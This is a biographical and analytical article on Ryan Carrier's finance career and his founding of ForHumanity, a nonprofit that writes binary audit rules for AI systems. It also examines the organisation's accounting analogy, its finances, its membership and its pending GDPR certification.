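# Ryan Carrier: From Finance to Founding ForHumanity

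## Carrier's career in finance

Ryan Carrier is a former fund manager who in 2016 founded ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes rules for outside auditors to use in checking artificial intelligence (AI) systems. He is its executive director and board chair, according to ForHumanity's *Board* page. ForHumanity's stated mission is to examine and reduce the downside risks of AI and automation. Its members draft the rules together, submit them to governments and regulators, and offer them to companies to adopt voluntarily. Before founding ForHumanity, Carrier worked in finance for about 25 years, by his own count. In *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, an episode of Pondering AI, he said his interest in auditing AI "definitely came from that background".

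Independent audit, the central idea in ForHumanity's work, has a long history in finance. An outside party checks whether an organisation complies with rules that the party did not write, and is liable for a false attestation. In a financial audit, for example, a company's managers draw up a statement of what it earned, owns and owes. An outside accounting firm tests the statement against published accounting standards and signs an opinion, and lenders and shareholders who have never seen the company's books rely on it. The weak point of this arrangement is that the company pays the auditor. Carrier's example of its failure is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Carrier says Andersen advised Enron on moving risks and costs off its balance sheet, then told its own audit partners how to treat them. He would let one firm sell both advice and audits, but not to the same client.

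ForHumanity's programme for applying this to AI is called Independent Audit of AI Systems. In AI Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*, he described its rules as "binary", meaning an auditor can find only that a company complied or that it did not. This is stricter than the financial auditing he modelled it on, where auditors make many judgements about estimates and about which errors are large enough to matter.

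### From Michigan to Macquarie

Most of what is public about Carrier's career before 2010 comes from one short biography. ForHumanity's version, *Ryan Carrier*, lists a degree from the University of Michigan, work for the International Finance Corporation and Standard & Poor's, and a post at the Australian bank Macquarie, with few dates. MIT Sloan Management Review's profile of Carrier, one of its panelists, adds that the degree was in economics and that he was a vice president at Standard & Poor's. Both pages open with the same sentence, so the magazine probably used text that Carrier or ForHumanity supplied, and the two are better treated as one source. No independent record of the degree or of his jobs at the International Finance Corporation and Standard & Poor's has turned up. Few people leave a public record of junior and middle-ranking jobs from as far back as around 1991, so the gap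 is no reason to disbelieve him.

When Carrier tells interviewers that he worked at the World Bank, he presumably means the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm. He worked there with the Emerging Markets Database, a collection of figures on shares traded in developing countries. Its publishers used these figures to calculate market indexes, which track the combined value of a chosen set of shares and usually give larger companies more weight.

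Stock exchanges in developing countries already published their own indexes, but each used its own method, so investors could not safely compare them. To solve this, the database's publishers sampled shares in every market and applied one method to all of them. EdgeFunders put the database's coverage at 54 markets and more than 2,200 stocks. By then, Standard & Poor's, the American financial data company, owned it. WatersTechnology's *Scrolling News* had reported the sale, under which Standard & Poor's would also run the corporation's stock indexes and combine them with its own.

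So two of Carrier's employers owned the same product, one after the other. He probably worked on the database for the corporation first and moved to Standard & Poor's with it or after it, but neither the biography nor his interviews give the order or the years. ForHumanity also states that he has done business in more than 55 countries and often spoken at industry conferences, but doesn't specify in which jobs.

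Index work consists largely of writing rules for which shares qualify, how much each one counts and when the list changes, and then applying those rules without exceptions. It seems closer to what ForHumanity does now than anything else Carrier did in finance, though he himself credits the industry's habit of managing risk.

According to ForHumanity, Carrier became a Chartered Financial Analyst in 2004, the earliest date in his biography. This professional qualification in investment analysis requires passing three exams and several years of relevant work. The institute that awards the charter keeps a member directory, so the claim is easy to check, but it was published without the institute's confirmation.

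Carrier next worked at Macquarie, in the late 2000s according to ForHumanity. When his next firm opened, the trade press described him as Macquarie's former director of commodity investor products. Commodities are raw materials such as oil, metals and grain, and investor products let a bank's clients bet on their prices without handling the goods. FX Markets' *Macquarie to offer bespoke beta and absolute return commodity products from June* describes the bank's plans for such products. Macquarie intended to sell institutions two kinds of commodity index, one that follows the market (beta) and one designed to make money whether prices rise or fall (absolute return). The article does not mention Carrier and may describe a time after he had left.

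Carrier's seniority at Macquarie is less clear. ForHumanity describes him as responsible for the bank's Investor Products business, but an eFinancialNews conference brochure lists Daryl French as the bank's senior vice president for investor products in commodity markets. The two could have served at different times or in different cities, and "director" is a common rank in banking that doesn't necessarily mean the head of a unit.

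Carrier has also said in an interview that he "ran a Wall Street trading desk for a time". A trading desk is a team that buys and sells one kind of asset for a bank or its clients. Neither version of his biography mentions one, but he may well have meant his job at Macquarie. In the interview, he mentions the desk after Standard & Poor's and the World Bank and just before his hedge fund, which is where the written biography lists Macquarie. FX Markets also described Macquarie's commodity investor products as an extension of its sales and trading operation. This is still a guess, because he gave neither the firm's name nor a date.

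### The launch of Nautical Capital

The best documented part of Carrier's career in finance is his work at Nautical Capital, a New York firm, during its first few months. Opalesque's *Newly formed Nautical Capital launches absolute return commodity strategies* (2010) dates the firm's launch to December 2009. Carrier was chief investment officer, a role normally responsible for how a firm invests its clients' money. The chief executive was David Henritze, previously a senior vice president for derivatives at the brokerage Fimat USA. The third senior manager was Raymond Murphy, the chief risk officer and a former fund manager at Graham Capital.

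The firm sold commodity funds, which pool investors' money and trade raw materials, usually through futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. Some of Nautical's strategies were discretionary, meaning that a manager decided each trade, while others were systematic, meaning that trades followed written rules, normally run on a computer. A simple rule would be to buy oil whenever its price is above its average for the past hundred days and bet against it whenever the price is below. Opalesque credited Murphy with developing the Active Commodity Indices that the firm listed among its products, so at least some of the early rule-based work was Murphy's.

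Bischoff (2010), in *Highlight on energy (7)*, gave the most exact description of any Nautical product. The firm's systematic product always had 30% of its exposure in crude oil and 10% in natural gas, and each position could be long (gaining when the price rises), short (gaining when it falls) or in cash. If oil rose by 10% in a month, the fund would gain 3% from oil if the position was long and lose 3% if it was short. On this description, the skill lay in choosing the direction, since the weights were fixed. Other Nautical products could hold up to half their money in energy.

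Henritze wanted investors to think of Nautical for commodities the way they thought of Fidelity for shares and PIMCO for bonds. PLANSPONSOR's *Nautical Capital Management Launches Commodity-based Funds* (2010) cited a press release in which the firm said it intended its funds to be the most diversified and comprehensive in the world. Hedgeweek ran much the same text without the superlatives. Nautical aimed the funds at institutions, endowments, family offices (firms that manage one rich family's money) and funds that invest in other funds. All three outlets carried the same remark from Henritze, so their agreement on the facts mostly reflects one announcement by Nautical.

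Nautical also planned two exchange-traded funds for the spring of 2010, one for crude oil and one for natural gas. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in such a fund on a stock exchange. The firm called the funds "listed hedge fund strategies" because they would trade by systematic rules, whereas an ordinary oil fund simply tracks the price. Opalesque wrote that the team had raised 20 million dollars for them. PLANSPONSOR and Hedgeweek called the sum a commitment, meaning a promise of money that might never be paid.

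It is doubtful that either fund reached the market. Sponsors must register shares in such funds with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling them in the United States. Teucrium, another sponsor, filed its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2010) for 30 million shares of a natural gas fund that June, around the time Nautical meant to launch. Web searches turn up no such document from Nautical, but this is weak evidence because the filing could be in the commission's database under the name of a trust or a partner firm. Only a search of that database would settle the question.

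The same searches found nothing on how much money Nautical managed, when its leadership changed or when it closed. PLANSPONSOR reported that the firm had been managing "partner capital" since December, which can mean either the founders' own savings or money from outside investors who join a fund as partners. The National Futures Association, the American industry body that most commodity managers must join, keeps a register of the people in charge of each member firm and the firm's membership dates. If Nautical joined, its entry would probably show when its leadership changed and when it closed.

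### Nautical in Carrier's later account

About fifteen years after the launch, Carrier told Nevala that he had spent the eight years before ForHumanity running his own hedge fund, that "we developed artificial intelligence to help us manage money", and that he was winding the fund up in 2016. Similarly, according to ForHumanity's biography, he "owned and operated" Nautical, a quantitative hedge fund that used AI algorithms. But the trade press reported in 2010 that the firm had a chief executive other than Carrier, and none of the launch reports found so far mentions AI.

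The accounts of who ran Nautical may differ only slightly. A chief investment officer can own all or part of a firm while someone else is chief executive, and the launch reports don't mention ownership. In a three-person management team, the person who directs the investments could fairly say that he ran the fund. It is also possible that Henritze left and Carrier took over. Partners in young investment firms often split up, and trade newsletters seldom report it when the firm is small. Either explanation would make "my own hedge fund" a reasonable description by 2016, though neither is documented.

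The lengths of time differ by about a year. Eight years before 2016 is 2008, when Carrier was apparently still at Macquarie, but December 2009 to the end of 2016 is seven years. He may have been rounding, or including the months of preparation before the launch.

Carrier describes the business as "something that I survived, but didn't thrive at". He says this because people hear "hedge fund" and assume he is rich. The remark is unflattering to him as a fund manager, which makes it easier to believe, and it fits what little is known about the firm's size. Hedge funds have traditionally charged about 2% of assets a year plus a share of any profits. A 2% fee on 20 million dollars would bring in 400,000 dollars a year, from which Nautical would have had to pay for three senior managers, an office and its data. It is unknown whether the firm ever managed that much money or what returns it made.

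The claim about AI matters most for what came later, because Carrier presents it as his technical grounding. By 2016, he says, "I know AI". The earliest dated copy of the biography to include the claim accompanies the podcast episode *67. AI Audits with Ryan Carrier* (Byford and Carrier, 2022), twelve years after Nautical opened. The claim is still compatible with the launch reports, because Carrier says his team developed the AI during the fund's life, and a firm three months old would have had little to announce. Fund managers in 2010 were also more likely to advertise a "systematic" or "quantitative" strategy than an "intelligent" one, whatever software they used.

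But systematic trading does not necessarily involve AI. The hundred-day rule for oil described above needs only a spreadsheet, while a program that works out its own rules from past prices is machine learning. A quantitative fund might use either or both. In the interviews and biographies that mention Nautical, Carrier has not said which methods his team used, who wrote the software or how much of the fund's money it controlled. It seems likely enough that a commodity fund with a systematic arm experimented with machine learning at some point between 2010 and 2016. For now, Carrier's own account is the only evidence of how much experience he had with AI, and so of how much he knew about it when he turned to its risks.

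## How Carrier came to found ForHumanity

Carrier gave his fullest account of the founding on Pondering AI, about nine years later. In 2016 he was closing his hedge fund, Nautical Capital, and the news was full of harm done by technology. He recalls Microsoft's chatbot Tay turning racist within 24 hours, Facebook influencing elections, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica exploiting Facebook users' data. He says people in finance do everything in the context of risk management, whereas technology companies preferred to "move fast and break things". He thought about his two young sons' future and "got scared". He started ForHumanity, a charity, "with no money and no plan", only a mission statement. He confined the mission to downside risks because the people promoting AI were already advertising its benefits.

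The part about Tay fits the dates: Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016, users had it posting racist messages, and the company withdrew it in less than a day. Cambridge Analytica fits less well, because the affair became widely known only in March 2018, when a former employee described the firm's collection of Facebook data to newspapers. The Guardian had reported in December 2015 that the firm was using such data for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. Carrier may have read the 2015 report, and by the end of 2016 Americans were arguing about Facebook's part in that year's election. But it seems more likely that he has misdated a later scandal to the year he founded ForHumanity.

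Carrier told an earlier version of the story, without these details, when Brunner, managing director of the Swiss foundation CognitiveValley, interviewed him around 2020. He said only that, more than four years before, he had looked at the spread of AI and automation and thought that reducing the downside risks would give everyone a better result. He did not mention his sons, but the interview was about audit standards, so he may have had no reason to. In both versions, he had the idea in about 2016.

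It is harder to say when ForHumanity became a legal body. PlainCharity's *FORHUMANITY INC*, a copy of US Internal Revenue Service data, dates the ruling on ForHumanity's tax exemption to April 2025. But ForHumanity was calling itself a tax-exempt public charity well before then, including in GoFundMe's *ForHumanity*, an undated fundraising appeal from when it had just over 100 contributors. The April 2025 ruling may not be the first, because the tax authority can give a charity a new ruling date, for instance when it reinstates a lapsed exemption. No incorporation date has turned up. Carrier may have run ForHumanity as a personal project for a while, and the biography published by Byford and Carrier says he launched it "personally". Carrier and ForHumanity are therefore the only sources for the 2016 founding date.

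The remark about having no money is easier to believe. Siviq's copy of ForHumanity's 2024 tax return, which lists five years of support, shows 1,300 dollars for 2020. The fundraising appeal had raised 1,651 dollars from 25 donations, against a target of 10,000.

### From a mission statement to a proposal

ForHumanity gives two dates for the start of its audit programme. *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, a page on its website, gives 2016. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) dates the organisation's founding to 2016 but its first writing about independent audit to 2017. The 2017 date is more specific and fits a charity that began without a plan. The website probably just repeats the founding year.

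The first writings were blog posts. The fundraising appeal links to several without dating them. Their web addresses indicate that they covered the concept of independent audit, its merits, and "SAFEAI" as a tool for concerned parents. SAFEAI was Carrier's name for a seal of approval that companies could earn. The post for parents suggests that his own reason for worrying had become part of the pitch.

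By 12 February 2019 he had a detailed plan. Carrier (2019), in *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation*, set it out for members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. He began with the ethical principles that others had already published, among them those of the engineers' association IEEE, the Future of Life Institute and Google. Carrier praised this work, but thought the next step was "genuine accountability", with outside firms checking whether companies did what the principles asked. His plan had seven steps:

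1. ForHumanity would divide the subject into five areas (ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity) and appoint someone to head each one.
2. The heads would hold two hours of open discussion every day, at times that suited different parts of the world, and keep a permanent online chat. Anyone who behaved decently could take part.
3. When a head thought the participants agreed on a good practice, he or she would propose it to them as a rule and ask for consent or dissent.
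4. The head would record the dissent, try to reduce it over time, and show it to ForHumanity's board of directors.
5. Every quarter the board would decide which rules belonged in the audit.
6. Audit firms would check companies against the rules. A company that fell short would have a fixed time to put things right, after which its failure would become public.
7. A company that passed could pay ForHumanity for the right to display the SAFEAI logo, including on its packaging.

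The seal was meant to make responsible AI profitable and irresponsible AI costly. This depended on customers recognising the logo and caring about it, so Carrier asked his readers to buy from companies that had it. He also told them that their votes would count as much as anyone else's, whether or not they were technical experts. In practice, the participants would advise and the board would decide. One advantage of this arrangement is that a large company could not get a weak rule adopted simply by sending hundreds of employees to vote for it.

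Carrier contrasted ForHumanity with credit rating agencies, which take their fees from the organisations they rate. Standard & Poor's, where he had worked on indexes, owns one of the largest. He argued that ForHumanity would have no such conflict of interest because it did not exist to profit from audits. But under the plan, its licence income would come from companies that passed, so very strict rules would reduce it. Carrier did not discuss this conflict, which is weaker than a rating agency's because ForHumanity would not audit anyone itself and a nonprofit's directors cannot keep the surplus for themselves.

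The plan also needed staff. Carrier described a dedicated team in 2019, and he told Brunner that ForHumanity's "funded model" would assign a full-time person to lead each discussion. ForHumanity, with 1,300 dollars of support in a year, could not have paid one such person, let alone five. It relied on volunteers instead, and its membership later grew well beyond the hundred or so mentioned in the fundraising appeal.

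### How to write a binary rule

Carrier insisted that every audit rule be binary. If ForHumanity could not write such a rule on some matter, it would leave the matter out of the audit. ForHumanity's reason is practical: when a rule is ambiguous, auditors tend to protect themselves from liability by assuming that the company has broken it. Clear rules therefore protect companies as well as the public. For the same reason, auditors cannot certify a company as partly compliant.

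ForHumanity's treatment of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, is an example of how a principle becomes a rule. The principle is that people who oversee an AI system should have a healthy scepticism about it. An auditor cannot observe how sceptical someone is, so in its manual ForHumanity requires companies to train these people about automation bias and to record who has taken the training. An illustrative version of the rule, using elements from the manual, would be "Every person who oversees the system shall complete training on automation bias each year, and the company shall keep a record of it."

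The auditor can now ask for a list of the people who oversee the system and compare it with the training log. If the list has twelve names and the log has eleven, the company has not complied. Any two auditors would reach the same answer, which is what Carrier wanted. But the rule measures only attendance, so all twelve people could complete the course and go on approving whatever the system recommends.

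Not every rule has to rely on paperwork. ForHumanity's manual lists six kinds of evidence, and five are documents of some sort: contracts, correspondence, internal records, procedure manuals and public disclosures. The sixth is physical testing, where an auditor might inspect network traffic to confirm that the company encrypts it, or watch staff restore a system from a backup. This works well for cybersecurity, where a system either does something or does not, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for ethics.

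The strength of a rule also depends on its verb. A company must comply with a "shall" rule. With a "should" rule, it can either comply or write down why it found the risk of not complying tolerable. With a "may" rule, it only has to record its choice and the arguments on each side. The auditor still has just two possible findings on a "should" rule, but a company can pass without doing what the rule recommends if it has explained why. This seems a reasonable way to treat companies that face different risks, though two companies with the same certificate may have behaved quite differently.

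Auditors also have more discretion than the word "binary" suggests. They have to decide whether a company's evidence is sufficient. ForHumanity gives them templates and lists of common mistakes to help, but competent auditors could still disagree about, say, whether a meeting's minutes show a real debate. Carrier seems to accept that the method is imprecise. In Busted Cubicle's *Call to Action*, he described turning laws and principles into auditable rules as "an art, not a science".

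### What Carrier took from accounting

Carrier was confident of the plan because, as he told Brunner, "We have done this before." He found three reasons why investors trust company accounts. Accountants work from common rules, auditors have to train and pass exams, and an auditor who signs a false statement has a great deal to lose and almost nothing to gain. ForHumanity copied all three. It writes the rules, runs courses and exams for auditors, and wants audit firms to bear the liability.

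ForHumanity took another safeguard, the separation of auditors from advisers, from the Enron scandal. In an article on trust for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, ForHumanity noted that Enron paid Arthur Andersen 25 million dollars for auditing in 2000 and 27 million for consulting. More than half of Andersen's income from Enron therefore came from work that an auditor did not need to do. Refusing to approve the accounts would have put all 52 million at risk. An auditor should be able to require a client to prove its compliance, but ForHumanity argued that Andersen had often constructed Enron's proof itself.

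Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, to the companies they audit. Auditors may sell other services, including tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves. ForHumanity overstates the Act when it paraphrases it as a ban on auditors receiving any other benefit from a client. ForHumanity's own rule is stricter, and its auditors may not sell an audit client anything besides the audit. ForHumanity also forbids auditors and advisers to refer clients to each other too regularly.

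ForHumanity's rule against advising and auditing the same client may have a gap. The licence terms forbid a firm to do both within a 12-month period. Read literally, this would let a firm help a company prepare for certification, wait a year, and then audit the system it had helped to design. ForHumanity may not have intended this, because elsewhere in the manual it forbids firms to audit clients they advise and gives no time limit.

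Separating auditing from consulting would have removed Andersen's consulting fees but not its $25 million audit fee, which was enough reason to keep Enron happy. ForHumanity's article accepted that dishonest companies can beat any transparent set of rules, because they can see from the rules what to get around. ForHumanity designed its audit for companies that intend to comply but might otherwise let things slip when they are busy. That aim is sensible and probably covers most companies, but it leaves the worst offenders to the courts.

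Liability may be the hardest part of financial auditing to reproduce for AI. An investor who relied on false accounts can calculate the loss and sue, but a job applicant rejected by a biased program will probably never learn of the bias. The applicant would also struggle to value the harm in money or to show that the auditor's certificate contributed to it. Audit firms will fear liability for AI only if the law or a contract gives someone a realistic claim against them.

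### The history behind the analogy

As part of his analogy, Carrier wrote in his 2019 post that the major accounting firms jointly formed the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) in 1973, and that this resulted in the rules known as generally accepted accounting principles. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later made these rules compulsory. Carrier told Brunner that the commission began requiring annual audits of all publicly traded companies in 1975.

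The first date is right, but the description is not quite accurate. The FASB and the committee that wrote the first international standards both began work in 1973, but American accountants had been issuing common principles through a committee of their professional institute since 1939. The FASB replaced that committee's successor, which critics considered too close to the accounting firms and their clients. So in 1973, responsibility for writing the rules passed from the profession to an independent board. This is a good precedent for ForHumanity, though not for the reason Carrier gives, because ForHumanity also wants to keep auditors from writing the rules.

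The second date, 1975, is about four decades too late. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies selling new securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and gave it the power to demand audited annual reports from listed companies, and the SEC soon used that power. ForHumanity's 2023 manual instead gives 1975 as the year in which the SEC made companies follow generally accepted accounting principles. That does not fit either, because the SEC had insisted on accounting principles with authoritative support since 1938 and formally endorsed the FASB's standards in December 1973.

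The error matters because Carrier uses the dates to argue for an order of events. In his account, an industry voluntarily agreed on its rules, which allowed governments to make them law. ForHumanity could then hope to write good rules and wait for regulators to adopt them. In the United States, the order was closer to the reverse. Congress made audits compulsory after a disaster, and most of the work on common rules followed under pressure from a regulator. Carrier's version has some basis, since many large companies had their accounts audited before the law required it, and private bodies have written most of the detailed rules since. But the history suggests that a voluntary scheme for AI would spread slowly until a law required it. ForHumanity seems to have reached a similar view, as its manual calls for mandatory audits.

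### Grey areas

A deeper difficulty with the analogy is that accountants measure more settled things. They record everything in money, and an auditor can check a company's recorded cash against its bank statement. Carrier told Brunner that people accept 99.9% of the numbers in accounts without question. He gave no source for that percentage, which is best read as a figure of speech. Accounts do contain many estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, but accountants agree on what they are estimating.

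For AI there is often no such agreement. Suppose a bank uses a program to decide on loans, and 100 people apply from each of two groups. In the first group 80 would repay, and in the second 50 would. A program that predicted perfectly would approve 80 people from the first group and 50 from the second. To approve equal numbers, the bank would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. Reasonable people disagree about which approach is fair, and an auditor cannot settle the question by examining the program.

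Carrier anticipated this objection in 2019. He expected many grey areas, and proposed breaking them into binary parts where possible and requiring disclosure where it was not. For example, the fairness of a bank's program may be a grey area, but the bank could still be required to publish its approval rates for each group, and whether it has done so is a yes-or-no question. Carrier wrote that the public could then "choose which shade of gray they prefer".

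Requiring disclosure is a good answer to the problem of writing the rule. An auditor can check a disclosure, and outsiders learn something the bank might otherwise have kept private. It is less convincing as protection for the people affected, who would have to find the figures, understand them and have another bank to go to. Disclosure also fits poorly with the SAFEAI seal, which Carrier wanted shoppers to use when choosing products. If the audit required only disclosure on some question, a company with poor results could publish them and earn the same seal as a company with good ones.

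## Running ForHumanity since 2020

Carrier dates ForHumanity's growth from March 2020, when he says it consisted of one person. But Steve Banowit, a manager with experience of start-ups and Wall Street banks, had joined the board in 2017, according to ForHumanity's board page. Carrier probably meant that nobody else was working on the audit rules yet.

As executive director, Carrier runs the American charity day to day and is responsible for the audit programme, and as chairman he leads the board. A ForHumanity speaker biography online in June 2026 still listed both titles. He is also president of ForHumanity Europe, which ForHumanity's *EU AI Act* describes as a "1901 association", the usual legal form for a French nonprofit.

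Siviq's copy of ForHumanity's 2024 tax return lists Carrier as president, working 60 hours a week for $40,000. That is about $13 an hour, less than New York's minimum wage for employees that year. ForHumanity reported the same sum as payments to independent contractors and listed no salaries, so it apparently had no employees. Carrier was the only officer or director it paid.

### How volunteers write the rules

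Anyone may join ForHumanity and get access to the draft rules. Members can comment word by word on any rule, definition or explanatory note, and propose new rules. Comments are public, so members can look for support from others. Experienced volunteers called fellows guide the discussions. ForHumanity considers every suggestion and makes the changes it thinks necessary until it "locks" the text. The 2019 plan gave the final choice of rules to the board.

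Contributors donate their work, and ForHumanity may license the result to auditors, consultants and software companies. Members who want to use the rules commercially need a licence too, even for rules they helped write.

This work can be slow. The group working on the EU's AI Act first met on 28 April 2021, a week after the European Commission proposed the law. Carrier told AI Data & Analytics Network that the group had met every week since, at first for two hours and later for three, to read the text line by line and turn it into audit rules. By the summer of 2024, it had met for more than 300 hours. The group's work has gone into two schemes, one for providers, which develop AI systems, and one for deployers, which use them.

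Carrier accepts that the schemes reflect only ForHumanity's interpretation of the law. Under the Act, a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, but following ForHumanity's schemes brings no such presumption. The Act also lets many providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, while Carrier wants outside audits to be compulsory for all of them.

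### Income and spending

ForHumanity's tax return divides its income into gifts and sales. Sales would include licences and training fees, but the return does not list the two separately. It shows no income from membership dues.

| Year | Gifts (dollars) | Sales (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,300 | 0 | 1,300 |
| 2021 | 13,450 | 17,000 | 30,450 |
| 2022 | 13,002 | 23,041 | 36,043 |
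| 2023 | 70,000 | 25,124 | 95,124 |
| 2024 | 12,000 | 17,137 | 29,137 |

ForHumanity received 70,000 dollars in gifts in 2023, more than in the other four years combined. The public copy of the return omits donors' names. In September 2021 Carrier called the organisation "unfunded" in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency. The letter opens *Comments of ForHumanity* (Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues, 2021). "Unfunded" was only a slight exaggeration, since the organisation's income that year was about 30,000 dollars.

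In 2024 ForHumanity spent 63,369 dollars, more than twice its income. It spent 40,000 on Carrier's pay, 17,187 on unitemised programme expenses, and 2,723 on computers and the website. Its cash fell from 36,950 dollars to 2,718, enough for about two weeks at that rate of spending. It must have found new money in 2025 or cut its costs, and Carrier's pay was by far its largest expense. The American tax return may not cover everything, because the French association is a separate legal body and could have other income.

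Having little money helps ForHumanity stay independent of the industries it writes rules for. It told the standards agency that ordinary standards bodies rely largely on industry funding and that it wanted to provide some balance. No company has given it enough in recent years to have much influence over it, except possibly whoever gave the money in 2023. The drawback is that it depends on volunteers to update the legal detail in dozens of schemes whenever a law changes.

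### Members, rules and trainees

Several sources for ForHumanity's growth are undated, but their contents help date them. The GoFundMe appeal must date from between March 2020, when Carrier says he was alone, and September 2021, when ForHumanity claimed at least 400 contributors. In the AI Data & Analytics Network interview, he looked forward to a conference "this September" and described the EU's new AI board as just getting started, which suggests the summer of 2024. He spoke to Pondering AI after the American election of November 2024 and said ForHumanity had been doing this work for five years, which suggests early or mid-2025 if counted from March 2020.

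| Date | People | Audit rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 1 | not given | AI Data & Analytics Network |
| Between March 2020 and September 2021 | more than 100 contributors, including or alongside 23 fellows | more than 3,000 | GoFundMe |
| 15 September 2021 | more than 400, 450 or 500 | "thousands" | Carrier and colleagues |
| Summer 2024 | more than 2,200, from 98 countries | more than 7,000 | AI Data & Analytics Network |
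| About 2025 | 2,500, from 98 countries | not given | Pondering AI |
| Undated, probably later | more than 2,600 | not given | ForHumanity |

All these figures are ForHumanity's own. The three for September 2021 come from different pages of one document, which calls the people "contributors" in one place and "experts and practitioners" in another. The figures may cover different groups, or some may come from older text that was never updated. The growth is large enough that the discrepancy hardly matters. A bigger limitation is that the total probably includes many people who signed up and never wrote a comment, since joining is free and carries no obligations.

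The number of rules is also hard to interpret. The figure in the fundraising appeal is for "lines of audit", while Carrier's later figure is for "risk controls, treatments and mitigations", and the two may not be the same unit. The rules probably overlap a good deal too. ForHumanity lists 11 schemes for data protection alone, covering the EU, Britain, California, Brazil, India, Bermuda and Dubai's financial centre. It deliberately harmonises them, so many rules in the Brazilian scheme presumably resemble rules in the European one.

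By the summer of 2024, more than 1,600 people had enrolled in ForHumanity's training centre, according to Carrier, who did not say how many had passed its exam. The centre teaches the audit rules, and those who pass can become ForHumanity Certified Auditors, as Carrier did in 2022. ForHumanity also offers modules on AI literacy, which the AI Act requires companies to teach their staff. Most of those enrolled cannot have paid much, because ForHumanity's sales from 2021 to 2024 came to 82,302 dollars, or about 51 dollars per person even if none of it came from licences.

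### Seeking approval in Britain and the EU

ForHumanity has worked on data protection since August 2020. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows regulators to approve certification schemes. A company that passes an audit under an approved scheme can use its certificate as evidence that it complies, though it remains responsible for any breach. Approval would give ForHumanity's rules official standing.

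ForHumanity first sought approval in Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. It had submitted a scheme to the Information Commissioner's Office, which approves them there, by September 2021. No record of approval has been found, and Carrier's later remarks suggest that there was none by the summer of 2024. He said then that the EU scheme would be the first in the world approved for AI systems under the GDPR, which he would be unlikely to say if the British regulator had already approved one. The 2021 letter refers to ForHumanity's "government approved audit criteria", but the phrase probably describes how the system was meant to work.

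The EU scheme covers only controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. If a bank scores loan applicants with a program that runs on another firm's computers, the bank is the controller and could seek certification, but the other firm could not because it is a processor. ForHumanity has drafted separate schemes for processors.

To get a scheme approved, its owner submits the criteria to a national data protection authority, and the other EU authorities have 30 days to review them. The national authority then requests an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes all the national authorities. The board has 8 to 14 weeks to respond, according to *Data protection*, a guide to the procedure by the trade association Eurosmart. A recent scheme submitted in Austria by the consultancy BDO roughly followed this timetable. The Austrian authority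 requested an opinion on 29 April 2025. The board accepted the file as complete on 17 June (EDPB, 2025) and issued its opinion in July.

In the summer of 2024, Carrier said that the board was reviewing ForHumanity's scheme and that he expected approval within 6 to 12 months. In about 2025 he was still waiting, and added "assuming we can get it done". In August 2026, ForHumanity's website still described what the scheme would do "if approved". The scheme was not on the EDPB's list of 12 approved schemes in June 2026, or among the ten schemes at the top of the board's register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, in August. It was therefore almost certainly still unapproved in August 2026, about a year after the latest date Carrier had expected. It may have been approved in the autumn of 2026, but no announcement has turned up.

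The delay probably arose before the scheme reached the board for a formal opinion. If a national authority had requested one in the summer of 2024, the board would have had to answer by about the end of that year. Carrier may therefore have meant an informal review, or the earlier review by national authorities, when he said the board was reviewing the scheme. ForHumanity says it has submitted the scheme to "European Data Authorities", which could mean either. Meanwhile, the board has continued to approve other organisations' work. According to the EDPB's *Certification* page, it adopted an opinion in April 2026 on an extension of Europrivacy, a general scheme whose owner is based in Luxembourg.

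The process may be slow for reasons other than the quality of the rules. An organisation with one paid worker may take a long time to answer regulators' questions, and a scheme specific to AI raises new ones. In the interview where he made the forecast, Carrier said his biggest lesson was that "everything takes longer than you think". Judging by their titles, none of the approved schemes on the two lists is specifically for AI, so ForHumanity's could still be the first. But several are general, and a company could probably use one of them to certify an operation that involves AI.

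### Evidence of use

The counts of members, rules and trainees do not show how many audits have been done. In its early fundraising appeal, ForHumanity wrote that it was "beginning to see audits performed in a test environment". In 2024 Carrier said that "numerous groups" held licences, some to build products or services on the rules and others to become compliant themselves. He named none of them, and in his two later interviews he did not name any company that had passed a ForHumanity audit.

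The tax return shows sales of 17,137 dollars in 2024, including any training fees, which sets a rough limit on the size of the licensing business. If ForHumanity had many licensees, each must have paid very little. There could still have been a fair number of audits, since the client's fee goes to the audit firm and ForHumanity may charge little for a licence while it waits for approval. The French association might also sell licences. But a widely used audit standard would normally bring its owner more than this.

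By about 2025 Carrier saw voluntary adoption beginning. He said organisations buying AI tools had started to ask sellers about bias, data protection and whether the model's decisions could be explained, and that some sellers wanted outside assurance as a marketing advantage. This is believable, but it is evidence of demand for assurance in general, since a seller could satisfy such a customer with another organisation's certificate or a well-written answer.

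### One person as director and chair

Carrier is ForHumanity's executive director and leads its board, whose main duty is to supervise the executive. He also keeps the charity's books and signed its 2024 return. He can exclude any participant from the drafting "at the sole discretion of the Executive Director". The excluded person may appeal to him, the board or both, so he could hear an appeal against his own decision.

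ForHumanity asks for more than this from companies. Carrier and colleagues recommended committees for objective oversight, board-level accountability and "management of single-point-of-failure risk", meaning that an organisation should not depend on one person or part. ForHumanity's own auditors would presumably question how much it depends on Carrier, who is its director, chair and bookkeeper, and the president of its European arm.

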